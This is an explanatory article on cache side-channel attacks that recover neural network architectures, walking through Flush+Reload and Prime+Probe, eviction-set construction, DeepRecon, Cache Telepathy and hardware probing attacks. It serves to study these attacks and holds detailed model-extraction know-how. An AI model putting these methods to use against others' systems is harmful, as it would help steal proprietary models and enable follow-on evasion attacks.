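# Stealing a neural network's architecture without its code or shared memory

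## What is stolen, and how does a shared processor leak it?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through layers of arithmetic. Engineers choose the layers, and training then sets the numbers inside them. Many owners keep both secret. Architecture extraction is an attempt to recover the choice of layers without the owner's consent. One method is a side-channel attack, in which the attacker infers what a program is doing from its effects on the hardware, such as timing, power use or memory traffic.

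The relevant side channel is the cache, a small, fast memory inside a processor that programs running at the same time often share. In 2018, two groups used it against neural networks. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues presented an attack called DeepRecon in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, and Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas presented Cache Telepathy in a paper of the same name. Both groups studied the victim's software library in advance. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which compares such attacks by what they require, reports that a 2020 attack, GANRED, needed neither that study nor any memory shared with the victim.

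### Architecture and weights

A network's architecture is the number, types, sizes and connections of its layers. Its weights are the numbers that it learns in training. A small example keeps the two apart. Suppose a network sorts colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, using three kinds of layer:

- A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture. At each position a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights and adds up the results.
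- A pooling layer shrinks the picture, here by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block.
- A fully connected layer computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of all its inputs.

| Layer | Settings | Size of output | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 8 filters, 3 × 3 | 32 × 32 × 8 | 224 |
| Pooling | 2 × 2 | 16 × 16 × 8 | 0 |
| Convolution 2 | 16 filters, 3 × 3 | 16 × 16 × 16 | 1,168 |
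| Pooling | 2 × 2 | 8 × 8 × 16 | 0 |
| Fully connected | 10 outputs | 10 | 10,250 |

The counts in the last column follow from the settings. A filter in the first convolution spans three colour channels, so it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights plus one constant, and eight such filters make 224. A filter in the second convolution spans the eight channels that the first one produced, so it has 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 weights plus one constant, and sixteen such filters make 1,168. The fully connected layer connects 8 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 inputs to each of ten outputs and adds ten constants, which makes 10,250. In total, the network has 11,642 weights, counting the constants. The table gives nearly the whole architecture, but it lists only the number of weights, not their values. Two companies could train this same design on different photographs and get different values.

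Researchers define "architecture" differently. Yan and colleagues include the activation functions (the simple non-linear steps that follow a layer's sums) and the connections between layers. Liu, Yuan and colleagues include the layers and their settings, but treat the connections separately, as the computational graph. The difference hardly matters for the network above, since each layer feeds the next. It matters for designs such as ResNet, a family of image classifiers in which shortcuts carry data past some layers. For these designs, an attack that recovers only a correct list of layers succeeds fully under the narrower definition but only partly under the wider one.

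The example also shows why hardware leaks the architecture more readily than the weights. The first convolution takes 32 × 32 × 8 × 27 = 221,184 multiplications, the second takes 294,912 and the fully connected layer only 10,240. Adding four filters to the first convolution would change the amount of work in both convolutions. Changing a weight from 0.3 to 0.7 would ordinarily not affect the amount of work or the memory accesses, because the processor fetches the number from the same address and multiplies by it with the same instruction. The pattern of memory use therefore depends heavily on the architecture and very little on the trained weights.

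### What an architecture is worth

The most obvious benefit of stealing an architecture is saved design work. To find a good architecture, engineers train many candidates on the same data and compare them, and Yan and colleagues say that training a single modern network takes hours to days. Guessing is impractical, because they count more than 10<sup>35</sup> architectures that an attacker without a side channel would have to consider for VGG, another well-known family of image classifiers. The owner loses more if it spent months on its own design than if it used a published ResNet, in which case the attacker learns only that it did so.

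Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker steal the weights. Usually, the attacker sends inputs to the victim network, collects the answers and trains a copy on them. The attacker must choose the copy's architecture before training it. Yan and colleagues state that the published attacks of this type require the victim's architecture, and that membership inference, in which the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, requires it too.

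An attacker does not always need to know the victim model's exact architecture. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who pick a substitute with at least as much capacity as they suspect the victim has. A rough guess at the architecture may be enough to make a copy that behaves like the victim, but it is not enough to steal the weights themselves, because a string of 11,642 numbers is useless to someone who cannot tell which filter each number belongs to.

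Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker make adversarial inputs, which are altered so that a network misjudges them. The attacker can train a stand-in with the same architecture, search for inputs that fool it, and hope that they also fool the original. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with an anti-virus program that contains a neural network. An attacker who repeatedly tests malicious files on the program may be detected. In their scenario, the attacker avoids this by getting the victim to install a browser extension that secretly monitors the cache while the anti-virus network runs. The attacker then reconstructs the architecture, trains a stand-in on public samples of malware and harmless software, and refines the malicious file offline. This is a motivating scenario, and it assumes that the stand-in resembles the original closely enough for the same file to fool both.

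In each of these cases, the architecture is either part of what is stolen or a tool for the next attack. Liu, Yuan and colleagues remark that in existing work no one tries to steal a complete network remotely; researchers attack the architecture, the wiring and the weights separately.

### What the attacker is supposed to have

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, can do and cannot do. Zhao, Li and colleagues divide it into goals, background knowledge and capabilities. For the attacks here, the goal is always the architecture, but the attacker's background knowledge and capabilities vary between papers. Eight assumptions cover most of the variation, and some are easy to confuse with each other.

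| Assumption | What the attacker has | What does not follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-location | A program running on the same physical machine or chip as the victim model | A place on the same processor core |
| Shared cache | A cache in which both programs compete for space | Any code or data in common |
| Shared memory | One physical copy of some code or data that both processes use | The ability to change that copy |
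| Code access | The ability to read and analyse the library that runs the victim model | A shared copy of the library in memory |
| Framework API | High-level commands for building and running networks of the attacker's own | Any contact with the victim model |
| Prediction API | A way to send inputs to the victim model and receive its outputs | A program running beside it |
| Administrator rights | Control of the operating system | A hand on the hardware |
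| Physical access | The machine itself, with room to attach a probe | An account on the machine |

Some very accurate attacks require physical access. Liu, Yuan and colleagues list several, including reading a small chip's electromagnetic emissions and tapping the connection between a computer and its graphics processor. A cloud customer cannot do any of this. The cache attacks assume a remote, unprivileged user, who can run programs on a machine but has no administrator rights. The attacker has to get a program onto the right machine. Hong and colleagues mention a login on a shared computer as well as the browser extension. Yan and colleagues point to cloud machine learning platforms that let customers upload their own code, where an attacker would look like any other customer.

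Shared memory and code access have separate rows because an attacker can have either one without being able to use it. Anyone can read the source code of a popular library, even if the cloud provider gives every customer a separate copy in memory. Conversely, sharing a library's memory with a victim is little help to an attacker who doesn't know what the library's functions do.

A shared cache helps an attacker only if the victim model's work passes through it. Yan and colleagues argued in 2018 that this was common for inference, the running of a trained network on new inputs, because Facebook and Amazon then relied heavily on general-purpose processors (CPUs) for it. But the largest networks now run on graphics processors and other accelerators, and a CPU's cache holds little trace of arithmetic done on another chip.

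#### Two things that go by the name of "API access"

An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands through which one piece of software uses another. In a paper, an attacker's "API access" can mean either of two quite different abilities.

The API of a machine-learning framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow lets a user describe and run a network with a few lines of code. An attacker with access to it can build the five-layer network from the table above, run it on the shared machine and record its effect on the cache. They can then change the number of filters and record the effect again. A network that the attacker builds and runs for comparison is called a candidate model. The attacker can do all this without involving the victim or reading the framework's internal code.

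The victim model's prediction API takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an answer, such as "cat, 93%". An attacker with only this access can query the model a million times from another continent, but they can't measure the cache because they have no program running on the model's machine.

Cloud companies add to the confusion by selling both services together. Zhao, Li and colleagues note that machine-learning platforms offer training APIs for customers who develop their own models and prediction APIs for customers who want answers from a finished model.

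A cache attack records nothing unless the victim model runs, so someone has to send the model an input. Hong and colleagues have their attacker wait for the victim to use the model normally, and they count it as an advantage that the attacker sends no queries. Liu, Yuan and colleagues let their attacker start the victim program at will. This gives the attacker a kind of access to the model, but the attacker uses it to make the model run and can ignore the answers.

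### How a cache works

A processor core can do arithmetic much faster than main memory can supply the numbers, and caches exist to close that gap. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical*, a 2015 paper by Liu, Yarom and colleagues that later attacks build on, gives typical figures for Intel chips. Each core has its own level-1 caches, which hold about 32 kilobytes each and take around 4 cycles to access, a cycle being one tick of the processor's clock. Most chips also give each core its own level-2 cache, of intermediate size and speed. The last-level cache, which all the cores share, holds several megabytes and takes around 40 cycles to access.

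When a program reads a number, the processor checks these levels in order. Finding the number in a cache is called a hit. Otherwise it is a miss, and the processor checks the next level. After a miss in the last-level cache, it has to read from main memory, which takes more than 150 cycles. Any program can tell a hit from a miss by timing its own reads, and all the attacks below rely on this.

Caches move data in fixed blocks called lines, usually of 64 bytes. A line cannot go just anywhere. Part of its address assigns it to one cache set, a small group of slots, and it may occupy any slot in that set but none outside it. If a set has 16 slots, engineers call the cache 16-way. For an 8 MB cache with 16 ways and 64-byte lines the arithmetic runs:

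- 8 × 1,024 × 1,024 = 8,388,608 bytes
- 8,388,608 ÷ 64 = 131,072 lines
- 131,072 ÷ 16 = 8,192 sets

In the simplest layout, the lowest 6 bits of an address select a byte within the line (2<sup>6</sup> = 64), and the next 13 bits select the set (2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192). Two addresses that are 64 × 8,192 = 524,288 bytes apart, or half a megabyte, therefore map to the same set. On a computer with 16 GB of main memory, 32,768 lines map to each set, which has only 16 slots. When all 16 are full and a program needs another line that maps to that set, the cache evicts one of the lines already there, typically one that no program has used for a while.

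The small network from before fits easily into such a cache. If each weight takes 4 bytes, the second convolution's weights fill 73 lines and the fully connected layer's fill 641. A network with about 2.1 million weights would fill the whole cache, and each pass through it would push out whatever other programs had left there. The intermediate results also take up space. The first convolution's output alone is 8,192 numbers, which fill 512 lines. Different architectures differ in how much data the processor reads, in what order, and over how long.

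### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe are the two standard ways to turn cache hits and misses into information about another program. In both, the attacker puts part of the cache into a known state, lets the victim run, and then checks whether the state has changed. Yarom and Falkner's *FLUSH+RELOAD* described the first method in 2014. Prime+Probe is older, and Liu, Yarom and colleagues made it practical on the last-level cache.

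| Step | Flush+Reload | Prime+Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a target | One line in a page of memory that attacker and victim share | One cache set, plus enough of the attacker's own lines to fill it |
| Set a known state | Flush the shared line out of every cache | Read the attacker's lines until they occupy the whole set |
| Wait | The victim runs | The victim runs |
| Measure | Time one read of the shared line | Time reads of the attacker's own lines |
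| Sign that the victim used the target | A fast read | A slow read |

The last row differs because the two methods measure different data. In Flush+Reload, the attacker times a read of data that the victim may have fetched in the meantime, so a fast read indicates that the victim used it. In Prime+Probe, the attacker times a read of data that the victim may have pushed out of the cache, so a slow read indicates victim activity.

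#### Why Flush+Reload needs a shared page

Memory is divided into pages, normally of 4 kilobytes, and an operating system often lets several processes share one physical page. If ten programs use the same library, the system can load the code once and show that copy to all ten. Some systems also search memory for pages with identical contents and merge them, which is called de-duplication. In either case, a process that tries to write to a shared page gets a private copy, so it can't change what the others see. Every process can still read the shared page and time how long each read takes.

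Suppose a line of the shared page holds the start of the function that computes a convolutional layer. The attacker flushes that line with `clflush`, an instruction any Intel program may use, and waits. If the victim model reaches a convolutional layer, its core fetches the function's code and brings the line back into the cache, so the attacker's next read of the line is quick. On the machine that Yarom and Falkner tested, nearly every read from the level-1 cache took 44 cycles, and more than 98% of reads from main memory took between 270 and 290. They set the threshold at 120 cycles to allow for the somewhat slower last-level cache. The gap is wide enough that the attacker rarely confuses a cached read with a read from main memory.

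Flush+Reload works only if the attacker and victim share a physical page, because the cache identifies lines by physical address. If each has its own copy of the library at different physical addresses, the victim's function call brings only a line from the victim's copy into the cache. The attacker's copy stays in main memory, so the attacker's reload is slow whether or not the victim called the function, even if the two copies are identical.

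Even with shared memory, the method makes errors. If the victim uses the line while the attacker is reloading it, the attacker misses the event. A longer wait between flush and reload makes this less likely, but the attacker then knows less precisely when the victim used the line. Processors also fetch data ahead of need, which can produce a fast read even though the victim never used the line. These defects are small, though. Working from a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer of the kind that cloud customers rent), Yarom and Falkner recovered on average 96.7% of the bits of an encryption program's secret key from a single use of the key. Their tests ran on otherwise idle machines in a laboratory.

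Sources disagree on how often cloud customers share memory pages. Liu, Yarom and colleagues reported in 2015 that virtual machine vendors advise against sharing memory between customers, and that no infrastructure provider was known to ignore this advice. Yan and colleagues, however, wrote in 2018 that public clouds use de-duplication widely. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, state that clouds disable de-duplication between parties that do not trust each other. This evidence suggests that Flush+Reload is unlikely to work between strangers in a public cloud today. It is much more likely to work between two users sharing one operating system, because Windows, macOS and Ubuntu share libraries by default, as Hong and colleagues point out.

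#### Why Prime+Probe needs only competition

In Prime+Probe, the attacker times reads of their own data and never touches the victim's memory. With the 8 MB cache above, they choose 16 of their own lines that all belong to one set and read them, which fills the set. If the victim then loads any line that belongs there, whether code, weights or an intermediate result, the cache evicts one of the attacker's 16. When the attacker reads the 16 again, the evicted line takes longer. This second read also refills the set for the next measurement.

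Keeping its library private does not protect the victim from this attack, because the two programs need only share a cache. TU Graz (2025) also notes as an advantage, in its lecture slides on cache attacks, that the attacker does not need the flush instruction, which some environments, such as JavaScript in a web browser, do not offer.

### What Prime+Probe gives up

Prime+Probe shows the attacker which cache set the victim used, but not which line. On the 16 GB machine, any of 32,768 lines could have caused the slow read. A Flush+Reload attacker can tell that the victim called the convolution function, while a Prime+Probe attacker sees only activity in, say, set 5,117 and has to work out from its timing whether it came from the convolution function, a weight or something unrelated to the network.

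Prime+Probe also samples more slowly than Flush+Reload, because it has to go through every slot of the set instead of timing a single read. Liu, Yarom and colleagues estimate that probing a last-level set takes about ten times as long as probing a level-1 set, because it has more slots and each one takes longer to access. Liu, Yuan and colleagues, who use Prime+Probe to monitor neural networks, warn that one round can take thousands of cycles, during which later activity overwrites the traces of earlier activity.

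This is less of a problem for an attacker stealing an architecture than for one stealing a secret key. Stealing a key may depend on observing a single short operation, but a layer is a long, repetitive computation, so the attacker can miss most of the details and still succeed. The second convolution in the small network takes 294,912 multiplications. A core that performs eight per cycle needs nearly 37,000 cycles for them, so a probe every 2,000 cycles would catch the layer about eighteen times. Layers in networks in practical use are commonly thousands of times larger.

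Noise is the harder problem, because every program on the chip stores its lines in the same 8,192 sets and a slow read looks the same whichever program caused it. Hong and colleagues chose Flush+Reload over Prime+Probe for this reason. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues measured the effect on Google's Cloud Run service, where established methods for the preparatory step of Prime+Probe took 10 to 24 times as long as on a quiet laboratory machine.

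### What Prime+Probe quietly requires

Besides a shared cache, the attacker needs several other things, including a precise clock. A hit and a miss in the last-level cache differ by over a hundred cycles, or a few dozen nanoseconds on a 3 GHz processor. The published attacks read the processor's cycle counter. A clock that ticks once per microsecond advances only once every 3,000 cycles on that processor, which is too coarse to distinguish a single hit from a single miss.

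The attacker also has to find 16 lines that fill a chosen set, a group known as an eviction set. This is difficult because programs work with virtual addresses, and the operating system translates these into physical addresses but hides the result from them. With ordinary 4-kilobyte pages, only the lowest 12 bits of an address stay the same after translation. Six of those pick the byte within a line. The other six are among the 13 bits that choose the set, which leaves seven unknown, so each of the attacker's lines could belong to any of 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 sets. To collect 16 lines for one set, the attacker has to gather about 16 × 128 = 2,048 candidate pages on average and then test which of them share a set.

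Liu, Yarom and colleagues took a shortcut through large pages of 2 megabytes, which leave 21 bits unchanged and so reveal all 13. Even so they could not simply compute the answer. Intel divides the last-level cache into slices, one per core on the chips they used, and spreads lines among the slices by a formula that it does not publish. They solved this by trial:

1. They took many lines that agreed in the known bits and added them one at a time to a collection, leaving out any line that the collection already evicted. The result held exactly enough lines to fill the matching set in every slice.
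2. They picked a line that they had left out and removed the members of the collection one by one. Whenever removing a member stopped the eviction, that member had to belong to the same set and slice as the line in hand.

For each choice of the known bits this took about 0.2 seconds.

Large pages are not always available, and caches have grown. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues studied a 28-slice Intel server chip, the most common kind they found in Cloud Run's data centres. With ordinary pages, a line could belong to any of 896 of the cache's 57,344 sets. An attacker who does not know where to look needs an eviction set for all 57,344. The researchers estimated that the best earlier methods would take at least 14.6 hours to build these on the live service, longer than a cloud program of this type usually stays on one machine. Their own method took 2.4 minutes on average. So an unprivileged attacker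 can meet the requirement, but only with a good deal of engineering.

The attacker must also remove the victim's data from the private caches. A read that hits in a core's level-1 cache never reaches the last-level cache, so the victim could reread the same weights repeatedly without the attacker noticing. The 2015 attack avoided this problem because the last-level caches of that time were inclusive, meaning they held a copy of everything in the private caches, and a line removed from the last level was removed from the private caches too. By filling a set, the attacker forced the victim's next read to go back to the last-level cache. Intel dropped this design from its servers with Skylake-SP. Attackers now fill the snoop filter instead, a shared directory of the lines held only in private caches. When a line's entry is removed from the directory, the line is also removed from the private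 cache. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues caution that Intel does not document these mechanisms and that their own account may have gaps.

Last, the attacker has to know which sets to watch and what activity in them means. Liu, Yarom and colleagues scanned the cache one set at a time for a timing pattern that matched the encryption software they were targeting. They could recognise the pattern because they assumed the attacker knew that software. Prime+Probe therefore removes the need for shared memory, but the attacker still needs a way to interpret the trace, the series of measurements taken while the victim runs. Yan and colleagues used both Prime+Probe and Flush+Reload, and they still had to analyse the victim's library in detail to interpret their measurements.

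## Why did the first attacks need the victim's library code and shared memory?

A company that designs its own architecture still usually runs it on a public framework, which calls the same function for every convolution in every network. DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy rely on this. The attacker works out which functions matter, watches when the victim calls them, and infers the layers from those calls. The attacker needs the library code to know what a call means, and shared memory to watch a single chosen function with Flush+Reload.

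DeepRecon monitors the framework, which calls roughly one function per operation, so the trace reveals the types and order of the layers. Cache Telepathy monitors the linear algebra library underneath, whose functions run many times within one layer, so the trace reveals mainly the layers' sizes.

### DeepRecon: one function for each type of operation

Hong and colleagues read the source code of TensorFlow 1.9.0-rc0 and chose ten functions to watch, eight of which correspond to types of operation. The table below lists these eight with the true counts for two networks and the counts the attacker observed, averaged over ten runs. Softmax turns the final scores into probabilities, and ReLU, an activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. A merge adds the outputs of two paths, as at the end of a ResNet shortcut, and a bias operation adds the constants.

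| Operation | TensorFlow source file | VGG19: true | Observed | ResNet50: true | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | `conv_ops.cc` | 16 | 16.2 | 53 | 54.7 |
| Fully connected | `matmul_op.cc` | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax | `cwise_ops_common.h` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | `numeric_op.h` | 18 | 18 | 49 | 48.9 |
| Max pooling | `pooling_ops_common.h` | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average pooling | `avgpooling_op.cc` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
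| Merge | `cwise_ops_common.h` | 0 | 0.6 | 16 | 15.9 |
| Bias | `bias_op.cc` | 19 | 18.7 | 50 | 49.8 |

TensorFlow calls the ninth function once per query, so the attacker can tell where one run of the network ends and the next begins. It calls the tenth only during training, and only for layers whose weights it is updating. An attacker who observes training can therefore also learn which layers the owner took unchanged from an existing network.

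The attacker first finds the functions' addresses in their own copy of the library. They then run Flush+Reload on the cache lines that hold these functions, as an ordinary user on the victim's operating system. This gives them an ordered list of operations from just one forward pass (a single run of the network on one input).

The list was nearly right, with errors in the table that add up to 1.1 operations for VGG19 and 2.3 for ResNet50. The errors fell in different places each time, and the researchers found no pattern that would let an attacker filter them out. They blamed other programs' cache traffic and the calls that Flush+Reload misses during a reload.

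They tested 13 architectures from the VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, Inception and MobileNet families, and some of the other counts were much worse. The attacker observed 98.7 merges in ResNet101, which has 32, and 151.7 in ResNet152, which has 50. In InceptionV3, the attacker observed 62.9 of the 76 ReLUs. The number of excess merges hardly varied with the length of the observation, so noise probably didn't cause them. Perhaps the watched code also served other element-wise operations.

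An attacker can still recognise a network if the miscount is the same every time. Hong and colleagues trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, on 50 observations of each architecture. The best tree identified the right architecture every time, and average accuracy in cross-validation was 90% for the architecture and 99% for the family alone. These figures apply only when the victim uses one of the 13 networks in the training data, because the trees would label any other network as one of those 13.

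#### Reconstructing a network from the list

To reconstruct VGG16, the attacker splits the observed list at the pooling layers. This gives five blocks with 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 convolutions, followed by three fully connected layers. The observed list had no errors, but DeepRecon cannot tell which of two published versions of VGG16 it came from, because C and D differ only in the size of some filters and the list fits both.

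ResNet50 has two kinds of block, one with four convolutions and one with three, so the attacker identifies each block by counting its convolutions. This list contained a few errors, but someone who knows how ResNets are built can still work out the architecture. Both reconstructions depend on such prior knowledge. Two years later, the same group described DeepRecon as limited to architecture families the attacker knows.

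As Yan and colleagues point out, DeepRecon gives the number and types of layers but not the number of neurons in a fully connected layer or the size of a filter. It does not give the weights either. Hong and colleagues recorded which lines of code ran as they varied the weights and inputs, and found that the matrix multiplications ran the same code every time.

One advantage of the coarse view is that the ten functions sit above TensorFlow's processor-specific code. Hong and colleagues therefore argue that the attack also works when a graphics processor does the arithmetic, because the CPU still runs the framework. They could have learned more about the layers' sizes by watching Eigen, the matrix library beneath TensorFlow, but only if the multiplications ran on the CPU.

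### Cache Telepathy: counting blocks of a matrix

Yan and colleagues targeted a lower-level operation, matrix multiplication. Fully connected layers are matrix multiplications, and frameworks commonly turn convolutions into them too. The framework copies the patch of the image under the filter at each position into a row of numbers, and stacks these rows into a matrix. It flattens the filters in the same way to form a second matrix. Multiplying the two matrices applies every filter at every position.

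A linear algebra library such as OpenBLAS does the multiplication. Large matrices do not fit in the fast caches, so the library splits them into blocks that do. The block sizes are constants in its source code, and an attacker who counts the blocks can calculate how large the matrices were. The multiplication has three dimensions:

| Dimension | Meaning in a convolutional layer | Block size on the test machine |
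|---|---|---|
| m | Positions at which the filters are applied (output width × height) | 512 |
| k | Numbers under the filter at one position (channels × filter width × filter height) | 256 |
| n | Number of filters | 16,384, copied in slices of 24 |

The attacker watches two functions. `itcopy` copies a block of the picture matrix into a buffer, and `oncopy` copies a slice of the filter matrix. For each block along k, OpenBLAS calls `itcopy` once, then `oncopy` once for every slice of 24 filters, and then `itcopy` again for each remaining block along m. The trace shows this sequence repeated for each block along k.

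#### One layer worked through

VGG-16 has a layer that applies 256 filters of 3 × 3 to a picture of 56 × 56 with 128 channels. Its dimensions are:

- m = 56 × 56 = 3,136
- k = 128 × 3 × 3 = 1,152
- n = 256

OpenBLAS makes the last two blocks equal in size rather than leaving a small remainder for the last one. Along m, it makes five blocks of 512 and two of 288, and along k, three blocks of 256 and two of 192. The 256 filters fit into one block along n, which OpenBLAS copies in 11 slices.

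The attacker does not know any of this, and works backwards from the trace:

1. The pattern occurs five times, so there are five blocks along k. The last repetition takes three quarters as long as a full one. The attacker assumes that time is proportional to size and calculates k = 3 × 256 + 2 × 0.75 × 256 = 1,152.
2. Each pattern contains seven calls to `itcopy`, so there are seven blocks along m. The last takes 0.5625 times as long as a full one, which gives m = 5 × 512 + 2 × 0.5625 × 512 = 3,136.
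3. Each pattern contains 11 calls to `oncopy`, so n is at most 11 × 24 = 264. Yan and colleagues assume that designers choose multiples of 64, and the nearest is 256.

The attacker then works out the layer's structure from these numbers. The number of filters is n. The previous layer had 128 filters, so the picture has 128 channels. Since 1,152 ÷ 128 = 9, the filters must be 3 × 3. The previous layer's output had 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions, four times as many as this layer has, so something halved the picture's width and height in between. This could be a pooling layer or a filter that moves two pixels at a time, and the attacker cannot tell which. Finally, a 3 × 3 filter would shrink a 56 × 56 picture to 54 × 54 unless the network added a border of zeros. The output is still 56 × 56, so the network did add one.

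Real measurements are less exact. In one part of ResNet-50, the attack measured m as 3,072 instead of 3,136. The method also needs at least one full block to compare with a smaller one, so it gives only a range if m or k is no more than twice the block size. For one ResNet-50 layer with m = 784, the measured range was 524 to 1,536. The attacker can narrow this range because pooling divides the number of positions by a square number. The attack measured 3,072 for the previous layer, and 3,072 ÷ 4 = 768 is the only such result within the range.

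The attack does best on large layers with conventional sizes, and it would recover very little about the five-layer example network from the previous section. That network's first convolution has m = 1,024, k = 27 and n = 8, and its second has m = 256, k = 72 and n = 16. No value of m or k exceeds twice the block size. OpenBLAS would copy either set of filters in a single slice, so the trace would not show that the second layer has twice as many filters as the first. The assumption about multiples of 64 would also be wrong.

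Yan and colleagues looked for the network's shortcut connections by measuring the pauses between multiplications. A pause is longer than expected if the framework also adds the outputs of two layers, which must have the same dimensions. The method worked in the early part of ResNet-50 but not in its third and fourth modules, where the matrices are small and every pause is short. They proposed identifying activation functions by watching the standard mathematics library, which sigmoid and tanh generally use and ReLU does not.

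#### How far the search shrinks

Cache Telepathy usually leaves several candidate architectures, so its results are counts of those candidates. Yan and colleagues tested it on a four-core Intel workstation with an 8 MB last-level cache, running the attacker and the victim on different cores under the same operating system.

| Victim model and library | Candidates before | After Flush+Reload | After Prime+Probe |
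|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, OpenBLAS | 5.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 16 | 16 |
| VGG-16, Intel MKL | 5.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 64 | 1,936 |
| ResNet-50, OpenBLAS | 6 × 10<sup>46</sup> | 512 | 512 |
| ResNet-50, Intel MKL | 6 × 10<sup>46</sup> | 6,144 | 5.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

The figures are from the version published in 2020. The count of more than 10<sup>35</sup> for VGG comes from the 2018 preprint by Yan and colleagues, which included all 16 layers of VGG-16. The published version includes only the five layers that differ from one another. With 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 possible filter sizes, each layer has 352 settings, so the five have 352<sup>5</sup>, or about 5.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, combinations. Both versions end with 16 candidates on OpenBLAS.

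The starting counts understate the original problem because they assume that the attacker already knows the number and types of layers. On the other hand, the candidates include only filter counts and sizes from a preset list. The list covers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but not a network with 100 filters in a layer. An attacker targeting such a network would train all the candidates without finding the right one.

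Yan and colleagues estimated the cost of training every remaining candidate architecture, assuming that each takes two days on a graphics processor rented at about $3 an hour. The 16 candidates for VGG-16 would cost about $2,000, the 512 for ResNet-50 about $74,000, and the 6,144 for ResNet-50 on MKL more than $884,000.

MKL is harder to attack because it handles small matrices differently, in a single loop with no copying, and Prime+Probe gave no useful information about them. Small matrices in ResNet-50's first and last modules account for most of the 5.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> candidate architectures. Without the last module, there would be 41,472 candidates.

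The method also requires the software to compute convolutions as matrix multiplications. Hu, Liang and colleagues object in *DeepSniffer* that graphics processors often use other algorithms. Yan and colleagues had written in their preprint that similar cache attacks should also work on those algorithms, but they did not test this.

### Does the Prime+Probe version need shared memory?

Sources disagree on whether every version of Cache Telepathy needs the attacker and victim to share a library in main memory. The University of Maryland's announcement about GANRED, *Work by Srivastava, Liu wins Best Paper Award*, says that existing cache attacks on networks analyse a library that must be shared in this way. Srivastava and Liu, who developed GANRED, say this requirement applies even to the Prime+Probe version of Cache Telepathy. Yan and colleagues write that Prime+Probe needs no page sharing,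 and in their account of the experiment only the Flush+Reload version shares the library.

In the Prime+Probe version, the attacker picks one instruction inside `itcopy` and one inside `oncopy`, builds an eviction set for the cache set that each instruction occupies, and probes both sets every 2,000 cycles. None of these steps requires reading the victim's memory, but the attacker does have to know which two cache sets to probe, and that depends on where the victim's copy of the library lies in physical memory. Yan and colleagues say that they built the eviction sets with the 2015 algorithm of Liu, Yarom and colleagues, but they don't say how they located the two cache sets.

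A shared library makes it easy for the attacker to find a group of their own cache lines that fills the same cache set as a given library instruction. The attacker reads the instruction in the shared copy, reads a group of their own lines, and then times another read of the instruction. If that read is slow, the group fills the right set.

Without shared memory, the attacker has to search for the cache sets that the library's instructions use. The library file shows where each instruction lies within its page, so in a cache with 8,192 sets, an instruction can be in only 128 of them. The attacker can probe these in turn while the victim model runs and look for the expected pattern of calls. Liu, Yarom and colleagues found encryption software in much the same way. The search takes more time and more runs of the victim model than an attack that uses shared memory.

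Srivastava and Liu's claim therefore overstates what the attack needs in principle, but the experiment does not refute it. The attacker and victim ran under one operating system, where programs often share libraries, and Yan and colleagues did not report a test in which the victim had a private copy of the library and the attacker had to find the right cache sets.

Both sides agree that the Prime+Probe attacker needs access to the code. The attacker uses it to choose the instructions to monitor, know the block sizes, and interpret and clean up the trace. In these experiments, Prime+Probe was much noisier than Flush+Reload and produced false signals in many consecutive measurements. Yan and colleagues used what they knew about the code to remove these false signals. They had chosen instructions inside tight loops, so a real call produced a long cluster of cache misses. They discarded short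 clusters and any that did not fit the regular spacing of the calls.

### Architectures from no known family

Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020), in *How to Own NAS in Your Spare Time*, used Flush+Reload to recover two designs without assuming an architecture family. One was MalConv, a malware detector that prepares its input in an unusual way. The other was ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image classifier found by neural architecture search, an automated search for good architectures. The attack recorded the framework's function calls, as in DeepRecon, and also how long each call took and how many matrix operations it contained.

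The trace of MalConv showed where two branches joined but not where they had split, which left 20 possible ways to connect the operations. The researchers had already measured how long layers with various settings take to run on the same hardware. They used these timings to estimate the settings for each possibility, then rejected every possibility in which the sizes did not fit together, which left only the correct one.

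ProxylessNAS-CPU is much deeper, so they first searched the trace for repeated sequences of up to nine operations and treated these as building blocks. This left 180,224 candidates, which the same process of elimination reduced to the correct one. For example, they counted 143 matrix operations in one layer that filters each channel separately. Channel numbers are usually even, which left 142 or 144 as the likely counts, and the layer had 144.

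Hong and colleagues compare the 12 hours of CPU time that the reconstruction took with 40,000 hours on graphics processors for an architecture search from scratch. The 40,000-hour figure comes from an earlier search, for a design called NASNet. The search for ProxylessNAS took 200 hours, although it started from an existing network. The attack still saves work, but less than in the comparison with NASNet.

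The attacker must also share memory with the victim and have the same version of the framework. For ProxylessNAS-CPU, they must know the search space, meaning the list of layers and the rules the search program used to build the network. They therefore already know the components of the architecture they are trying to recover.

### Attacks through the hardware

An attacker with physical access to the machine doesn't need the victim's library code or shared memory. CSI NN uses the electromagnetic emissions of small embedded chips. Hu and colleagues attack a computer with a graphics processor, and assume the attacker knows nothing about the victim model or the software that runs it.

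DeepSniffer can take its measurements in two ways. The attacker can use electromagnetic emissions to estimate how much data each step of the computation reads and writes, and how long the step takes. This is enough for networks in which each layer feeds only the next. For more complicated networks, the attacker taps the graphics processor's memory bus and the PCIe connection between that processor and the CPU. Hermes, another attack of this type, also taps PCIe. DeepSniffer uses only the memory addresses on the bus, so encrypting the data would not stop it.

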